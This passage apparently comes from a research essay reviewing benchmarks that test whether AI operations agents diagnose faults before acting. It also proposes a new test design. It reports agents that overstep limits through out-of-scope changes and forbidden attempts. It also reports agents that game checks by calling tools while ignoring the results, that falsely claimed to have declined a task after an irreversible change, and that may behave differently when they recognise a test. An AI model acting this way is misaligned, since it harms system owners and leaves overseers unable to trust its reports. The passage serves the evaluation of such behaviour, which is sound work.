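GPT-5 lacked complete evidence for almost half of its correct diagnoses. On the train-ticket service, it reached the correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 29.4% of cases. Qwen3-14B often collected all the evidence it needed but still named the wrong fault. Scoring only the diagnosis would show that Qwen3-14B was worse, but not that it needed help interpreting evidence while GPT-5 needed to collect more.

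The process scores can also differ between agents that get equally good results. When Wang and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.1 inside two different agent programs, both diagnosed 84% of the online shop's faults correctly. One collected complete evidence in 68% of cases and the other in 81%.

An agent's evidence might look incomplete only because the agent found the cause by a valid route that was missing from the graph. To see how often this happened, Wang and colleagues read 100 runs by three models in which the diagnosis was right but the evidence was incomplete. In 5% of them, the agent had established the cause by such a route. In 22%, the evidence still fitted more than one fault and the agent had guessed. In the other 73%, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without looking at the setting or component behind it.

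That last group is hard to judge. A specific enough error message may already rule out the rival explanations, in which case stopping there isn't premature closure. Wang and colleagues count these runs as incomplete because they think an engineer should see the faulty setting before changing it. That rule is sensible for a risky repair, but it is stricter than avoiding premature closure requires. If the 22% also held for GPT-5 on its own, it would have guessed in about 7% of the online shop cases (0.22 × 33.1%), far fewer than a reader would assume from the headline figure.

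In one of their examples, the agent does seem to have guessed. The service that lists a shop's products had slowed from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly reported that somebody had put an artificial delay in the service's code without ever opening that code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. The benchmark gives agents a list of the possible fault types, which probably made the fault easier to guess than it would be in a real company.

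Repeating a check is always a waste here because the recorded answers never change. On the online shop, the weakest model tested, Qwen3-8B, averaged almost 16 steps and collected complete evidence in only 19% of cases, and 45% of its checks were repeats. On a live system, repeating a check can reveal an intermittent fault or show whether a repair has worked, so anyone using this measure there would have to allow for useful repeats.

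### Which changes an agent made

Cloud-OpsBench can't measure reckless changes because its agents can't make any. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a live application to look after while about sixty faults arrive over an hour, with about six active at a time. A program activates the agent every two minutes and shows it all the alerts so far. The agent can restart programs, change settings, return to an earlier version or rewrite code.

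Their measure of intervention risk counts two kinds of bad action. The first is a change outside the affected scope of the incident that the agent was dealing with, meaning the services that the fault could have disturbed. The second is an attempt at something forbidden, such as reading protected passwords or deleting the whole application's workspace, even if the software blocks it:

risk = (changes outside the scope + forbidden attempts) / (all executed changes + forbidden attempts)

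In their worked example, an agent carries out ten changes, two of them outside the scope, and attempts one forbidden operation. Its risk is (2 + 1) / (10 + 1) = 0.273.

None of the ten methods tested attempted anything forbidden, so the published scores reflect only changes outside the scope. The riskiest was ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, which scored 0.217 with the model Kimi K2.5 and 0.349 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Code scored zero with both models, but it also repaired none of the faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were still active.

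These scores are based on very few actions. ReAct with Kimi made only 46 changes in three runs. When Tian and colleagues repeated one of those runs with two other fault schedules, the risk rose from 0.136 to 0.250 with one and 0.593 with the other. The main comparison is fairer because all the methods faced the same schedules, but small differences between the methods probably mean little.

A low risk score is also weak evidence that the agent's changes were well founded. Of ReAct's 46 changes, 44 were to services with a real fault that it never repaired. In another run, Claude Code correctly identified a service that was failing because of a bad software version. It made two useless changes to the settings and attempted a third change, which the software rejected, before returning to the earlier version too late to count. The wasted changes were to the right service, so their scope alone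 doesn't make them risky. The old measure of first replacement effectiveness would probably have caught them.

The formula has other weaknesses. An agent could lower its score by making harmless changes inside the scope. Ten more such changes would reduce the 0.273 in the worked example to 3 / 21 = 0.143. The formula also gives a needless restart the same weight as an attempt to delete everything, although Tian and colleagues halve the benchmark's main score if an agent attempts a forbidden operation.

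The score also doesn't seem to track harm to users very well. One method gathered measurements, used Kimi to make a plan once per round, and carried the plan out. Its risk was only 0.015, but users had about 50% more failed and slow requests than when no agent was running. With ReAct, whose risk was 0.217, they had 13% fewer than with no agent. Each application had only one recording without an agent to compare against, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, these results are a reason to report risk and harm separately.

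SRE-Marathon collects a little of what a PARI interviewer would ask for. Before most kinds of change, the agent has to name an incident it has already reported, which gives at least a nominal reason for the change. Orbit, an agent that Tian and colleagues built, must also state the expected effect of each tool call and the check that will confirm it. This amounts to a precursor and a plan for interpreting the result. In these runs Orbit grouped alerts well but never changed anything, so the experiment can't show whether stating a reason leads to better repairs.

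### How well the scores match expert judgement

The 1954 test and the new benchmarks measure different parts of the same work:

| Method | What it captures | Role of experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUTOMASTS | Order, number and kind of checks and replacements | Three judges rated performances; the best measure correlated with their ratings at 0.5 |
| Navy programme | Accuracy, time, errors and inefficient checks | Planned comparison with instructors' ratings |
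| PARI | Reasons for actions and interpretations of results | Experts set and solve the problems |
| Cloud-OpsBench | Facts established before the diagnosis | Practitioners reviewed the evidence graphs |
| SRE-Marathon | Changes outside the incident's scope and forbidden attempts | No comparison with expert ratings |

Wang and colleagues had two experienced practitioners independently review every evidence graph, with a third to settle disagreements, and revised 9.4% of the graphs as a result. This is good evidence that the graphs contain relevant facts, but weaker evidence that an agent with a higher score has investigated better, because the researchers did not compare the scores with practitioners' ratings of whole investigations. SREGym's diagnosis scores did agree closely with a human expert's, but they cover only the answer, not the search that led to it.

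Tian and colleagues calculate everything from recorded events, so rescoring the same run gives the same number. But repeatable scoring isn't enough, as AUTOMASTS shows. It presumably counted actions accurately too, yet its best measure explained only a quarter of the variation in the judges' assessments.

The evidence graph may match expert ratings better than the AUTOMASTS measures do, since it credits what a check established and takes some account of order. But it might match them worse if the judges, like the Risø technicians, see nothing wrong with stopping once the answer is clear enough to act on. Judges who work with risky repairs would probably agree with Wang and colleagues. A comparison with expert ratings would therefore have to specify how serious a wrong repair would be, or the judges could disagree about the same run for good reasons.

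Cloud-OpsBench scores evidence but not interventions, and SRE-Marathon scores interventions without checking what evidence the agent had for them. Henneman and Rouse's count of premature replacements covers both, because a replacement is premature if it is made while other explanations are still possible. They could count these because, in their problems, they could work out which faults remained possible after each check. Nobody can list every possible fault in a live cluster, so a scorer there would have to choose a few plausible alternatives and check whether the agent had ruled them out before it changed anything.

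## Building a test of whether an agent diagnoses before it acts

Four benchmarks published in 2026 score agents on whether their evidence justified what they did next. Together they supply most of the parts needed to test whether an agent diagnoses a fault before trying to repair it, though none of them quite tests that itself.

### Four tests that come close

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists the facts an agent must establish before each action. Before refunding a charge, for example, the agent must confirm that this charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. Some cases call for no action, and the agent passes these only if it investigates before declining to act. Where exactly one action was correct, agents that acted did so too early 37–67% of the time, depending on the model and the software around it. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten combinations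 of model and software acted correctly at least 93% of the time. This is the most direct test of whether agents check before they act. But the facts are conditions for an action, such as an amount or an authorisation, so the agent can look them up without choosing between rival explanations of a fault.

In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had agents analyse factory data in stages. Whether a stage is valid depends on an earlier check. For instance, it makes no sense to calculate how well a process meets its specification if the process is unstable. For each of 40 decision points, the researchers prepared data that passed the check and data that failed it. On average, 13 models took the right route 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% when it failed. No model took the right route in both cases at more than seven decision points.

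The 19% figure is strict because it counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even one the agent left out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions where the check had failed. A calculation also changes nothing in the factory, so it is not an intervention.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or query the other. It gets credit only for handling both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. The test covers only the choice between acting and not acting, whereas a troubleshooter usually has to choose between several repairs.

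*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the most freedom. The agent investigates a failing production system, such as a greenhouse, and has 15 experiments in which it can measure or change things in any order. Some controls remove the cause, some only relieve the symptom, and some do harm. The agent then recommends a repair, and the researchers simulate its effect. The share of acceptable answers ranged from 0% to 43% across 12 models. But each experiment uses a fresh batch, so a reckless change does no lasting damage, and the score depends on the final answer.

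### One symptom, two faults

The test below combines these methods in a way nobody has yet tried. It would use a live or simulated system and let the agent check and intervene in any order. SREGym cannot show whether an agent would choose to diagnose first, because it has the agent submit a diagnosis before the repair. Recorded cases are also unsuitable, because they lack results for tests that nobody ran at the time. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), which replays real emergency-room visits, an agent that orders a reasonable test the doctors never ordered gets no result, and the test still counts against it.

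The core of the test is a pair of faults that have the same symptom but need different repairs. Take an online shop whose order service has stopped completing orders:

- **Stale settings.** The service is using the payment provider's old address. An engineer has already corrected the settings file, but the service reads it only when it starts. A restart repairs the fault, and no paid orders are waiting.
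- **Changed password.** Somebody has changed the database password, so the service cannot save anything. It is holding 40 paid orders in memory, and a restart would erase them. The right repair is to reinstate the old password, after which the service saves the orders.

The agent gets the same alert for both faults. It can tell them apart by reading the database's log, which shows refused logins only when the password has changed. Restarting is the usual remedy for a stuck program, so an agent that acts from habit restarts it in both cases, passing one and losing the orders in the other.

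The harm from a wrong restart has to be large enough to make checking clearly right. Suppose reading the log takes 1 minute, a restart takes 2, and staff would need 120 minutes to re-enter the lost orders. By the check-or-act rule, the agent should read the log first if the chance that a restart is the wrong repair is above 1 / (2 + 120), or about 0.8%. It should therefore skip the log only if it is more than 99% sure that a restart is right. If the harm were much smaller, an agent that knows restarts usually work could reasonably restart without reading the log.

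Parts of this design have precedents. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a task in which someone complains about a correct software upgrade, and rolling it back would restore an older, defective state. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, list valid and invalid repairs for each of 302 incidents. Clark and colleagues supply software that can plant 3,623 workable combinations of fault and component. This design adds matched pairs of faults, in which the standard repair for one fault does harm when applied to the other.

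The damage should also be irreversible in some cases. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a flight and only then found that no suitable replacement existed. To make such mistakes easy to detect, they sort tools into those that look something up, those that verify a condition, and those that commit a change. The agent must be able to discover the danger in advance, for example from documentation explaining that the system keeps unsaved orders in memory, because otherwise passing the test would depend on luck.

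The test's builders should also try out each case before any agent sees it. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) confirm that the intended repair passes and that doing nothing fails. For matched faults, the builders should also apply each repair to the other fault and confirm that it fails or does the expected damage.

### Cases where acting first is right

If every case rewarded checking first, an agent could do well by always delaying. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) found that caution has drawbacks in a system that carries out a repair only when its confidence is above a set level. Raising that level from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to below 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65%, and the share of cases that needed a human rose from 5% to 80%.

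The shop therefore needs a third case, in which the right first step is to act without a diagnosis. This time, according to the documentation, the service writes every order to disk before accepting it, so a restart loses nothing. Retrieving the database log takes 10 minutes. Reading it could save at most a needless 2-minute restart, so the agent should restart first, however unsure it is of the cause. This is still the right decision if the password turns out to be the problem and the restart doesn't help. The agent then has to find and remove the fault. None of the four benchmarks appears to include a case like this.

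Suppose the test has 20 such groups of three, or 60 cases. An agent that always restarts first chooses the right first intervention for the stale settings and for the orders saved on disk, so it gets 40 of the 60 cases right. An agent that always reads the log first handles both original faults correctly but delays needlessly in the third case, so it also gets 40. If a group counts only when the agent gets all three cases right, both agents score zero. This rule extends Liu and colleagues' scoring from pairs to groups of three.

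### The same agent under different instructions

The researchers would then run the same agent on every case under three sets of instructions, returning the system to the same broken state before each run. In the first, they would ask it only to get orders working and remove the fault. In the second, they would also ask it to find the cause before changing anything, unless waiting would do more harm. If the agent scores higher with the second set, it was able to diagnose first but didn't do so unprompted.

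Small differences in the wording of the instructions can change the results. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment with already-fixed bugs, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. That share fell to 47.5% when the model was told to reproduce the bug first, and rose to 88.5% when it was also told that it was allowed to make no changes.

An instruction can also help in one kind of case and hurt in another. When Peng and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that stopping for good reason counted as finishing the task, its correct decisions after a failed check rose from 23% to 79%, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The researchers should therefore report the instruction's effect separately for cases that call for checking first and those that call for acting first.

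The third set of instructions supplies the diagnosis. If the agent now succeeds where it had failed, finding the cause was probably the obstacle. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* reports that supplying a diagnosis raised successful code repairs from 48.5% to 70.9% with one model and from 31.2% to 56.1% with another. If the agent still fails, the difficulty lies in the repair. Qi and colleagues found that even after correctly identifying the faulty program and the type of fault, the methods they tested chose an invalid repair in 39.5–62.0% of cases. One example is restarting a program when the fault is in the system that looks up network addresses.

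### Scoring two agents that both fix the fault

Suppose two agents face the changed password. Each check takes 1 minute and each intervention takes 2. Agent 1 makes twelve checks and then restores the password. Agent 2 looks at the order service and restarts it, which erases the 40 orders. It sees that orders are still failing, restarts the payment service, and raises the website's memory limit. Then it reads the database log and restores the password.

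| Score | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks | 12 | 3 |
| Interventions | 1 | 4 |
| Outcome: fault removed and service healthy | Pass | Pass |
| First intervention was a valid one | Yes | No |
| Collateral damage: orders lost | 0 | 40 |
| Collateral damage: healthy services changed | 0 | 2 |
| Minutes until the repair | 14 | 11 |

Both agents get the same outcome score, and Agent 2 looks better on time alone. The first-intervention score shows that Agent 2's first change was wrong, but the score would be the same if that change had been harmless. The collateral-damage score reflects the orders lost because of that change. If the service had kept its orders on disk, Agent 2 would have lost none, and its quicker repair might have been the better one.

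These scores don't prove that Agent 1 made a diagnosis. It may reinstate passwords by habit, just as Agent 2 restarts programs. Its result on the stale settings would settle the question, because that habit would fail there.

Agent 1 may also have waited too long. If it read the database log on its third check, the other nine checks kept the shop closed for nine more minutes. Feng and colleagues also count it as an error to keep waiting once the evidence is sufficient. Tian and colleagues' measure of failed and slow requests would show how the delay affected users. If 50 customers a minute were trying to order, the nine extra checks would have added 450 failed requests.

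A repair can pass an outcome test without removing every fault. In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) planted faults in the navigation software of simulated robots and graded each repair by how the robot then drove. Claude Opus 5.5 passed every hidden check on 49 of 50 tasks that had two faults, but it removed both faults in only 17 of those 49. In one task, it corrected a setting that made the robot steer too weakly but did not restore a missing speed limit, because the missing limit caused trouble only when the steering was weak. Most of the remaining faults were settings whose correct values were not in the documentation, so some may have been impossible to identify. A scorer who knows which faults are present can check for them directly and report "service restored" and "fault removed" separately.

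*DISCERN* (2026) plants problems in scientific tasks and separates the stages further, recording whether an agent missed the problem, noticed it but explained it wrongly, explained it correctly but did nothing, or explained it correctly and acted. GPT-4.1 noticed the problem but misdiagnosed it in 35 of 71 tasks, which a pass rate alone would not show.

### How many cases are enough

A pass rate from a small test is imprecise. For n independent cases and a pass rate p, the 95% margin of error is about

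1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 60 cases and a pass rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 60) = 0.127, or about ±13 points, so the true rate could easily be 40% or 60%. With Gloaguen and colleagues' 200 cases, the margin is about ±7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Scoring the cases in groups of three widens the margin of error further, because 60 cases make only 20 groups. At a 50% pass rate, the margin is about ±22 points, and reducing it to ±13 would take 60 groups, or 180 cases.

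Comparing the same agent under two instructions is more efficient, because both runs use the same cases. Suppose the agent passes 30 of 60 cases with the plain instruction, and telling it to diagnose first turns 12 failures into passes and 3 passes into failures. The gain is 9 cases, or 15 percentage points. If the two runs had used unrelated cases, the margin of error would be about ±17 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Counting only the cases that changed reduces the margin to about ±12 points.

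Results from variants of one case are not independent either. Peng and colleagues' 19% comes from 676 decisions. If those decisions were independent, the margin would be ±3 points, but the published interval runs from 8% to 30% because the 13 models all faced the same 15 industrial cases. Ten versions of the online shop would add much less information than ten different systems.

### How an agent could pass without diagnosing

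An agent can make the expected check and ignore the result. This becomes more likely if developers train agents on a score that rewards checking. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases. Three agents still acted in 46.5–53.5% of the runs they completed, though they acted 37–45 percentage points more often when they could read the record. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, it called the tool that should have returned it, though not necessarily before acting. In Peng and colleagues' tests, agents made 174 errors in which they correctly recorded a failed check and then ran the analysis it ruled out.

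A check should earn credit only if its result affects the next step. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) uses the same rule to decide which checks are worth running. A scorer can apply the rule by changing only the decisive entry in the database log and running the agent again. If the agent still reinstates the password when the log shows no refused logins, it wasn't using the log.

A check can also be useless even when the agent acts on the result. In one of Dan's tasks, Opus could not see the code and had to identify the robot's faults by measurement. It measured the robot's top speed on a straight to find out whether the speed limit was missing. The reading was normal, so Opus ruled that fault out. But another line of code capped the top speed anyway, so the reading would have been the same with or without the fault. A score based on the number of checks would have given Opus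 credit for this one. The scorer should work out in advance which results would distinguish the planted fault from other possible faults.

An agent's written reasons may not be its real ones. Liu and colleagues found agents that made an irreversible change and then claimed to have declined the task. The main scores should therefore exclude written reasons, but testers can check them separately. If an agent writes that it restarted a service because memory use was high, testers can restore the system to its state just before the restart, set memory use to normal and let the agent continue. If the agent still usually restarts the service, high memory use was probably not the reason. This takes several runs because an agent may choose differently each time even when nothing has changed.

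Published faults can end up in a model's training data, and an agent that remembers the answer doesn't need to diagnose the fault. Fu and colleagues plant new faults and block the agent's access to sites that host the applications' code. Liu and colleagues built software that generates new pairs of tasks. Chen and colleagues go further by giving the controls realistic names but random effects, so an agent can't identify the cause by remembering facts about greenhouses.

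Random effects also make genuine experience useless, although recognising familiar patterns is a large part of what experts do. A fairer test would include both ordinary and unfamiliar faults. The researchers could then plant the same ordinary faults in components that no published case has used. If the new versions were no harder, a large drop in the score would suggest that the agent had memorised answers.

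Finally, an agent may recognise that it is being tested and take more care than it would on a real task. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one test and one real task, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time. They keep their instructions short and plain to avoid obvious clues that the task is a test. A bigger clue is that the system is always broken. In their comparison of 13 benchmarks, only ORCA-Bench fully included cases with no fault, and its agents cannot make repairs. Adding healthy systems with false alarms would remove that clue and penalise agents that make needless changes.

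The best safeguard is to compare the test with real work. A company could take 60 real incidents the same agent had handled and ask engineers, without telling them how each one ended, whether the agent's evidence justified its first intervention. If they approved 50% of first interventions in real incidents and 80% in the test, the gap would be larger than the margin of error. This could be because the agent recognised the test or because the real incidents were harder. To help separate these explanations, the engineers could also rate the difficulty of every case, and the company could compare only cases of similar difficulty.
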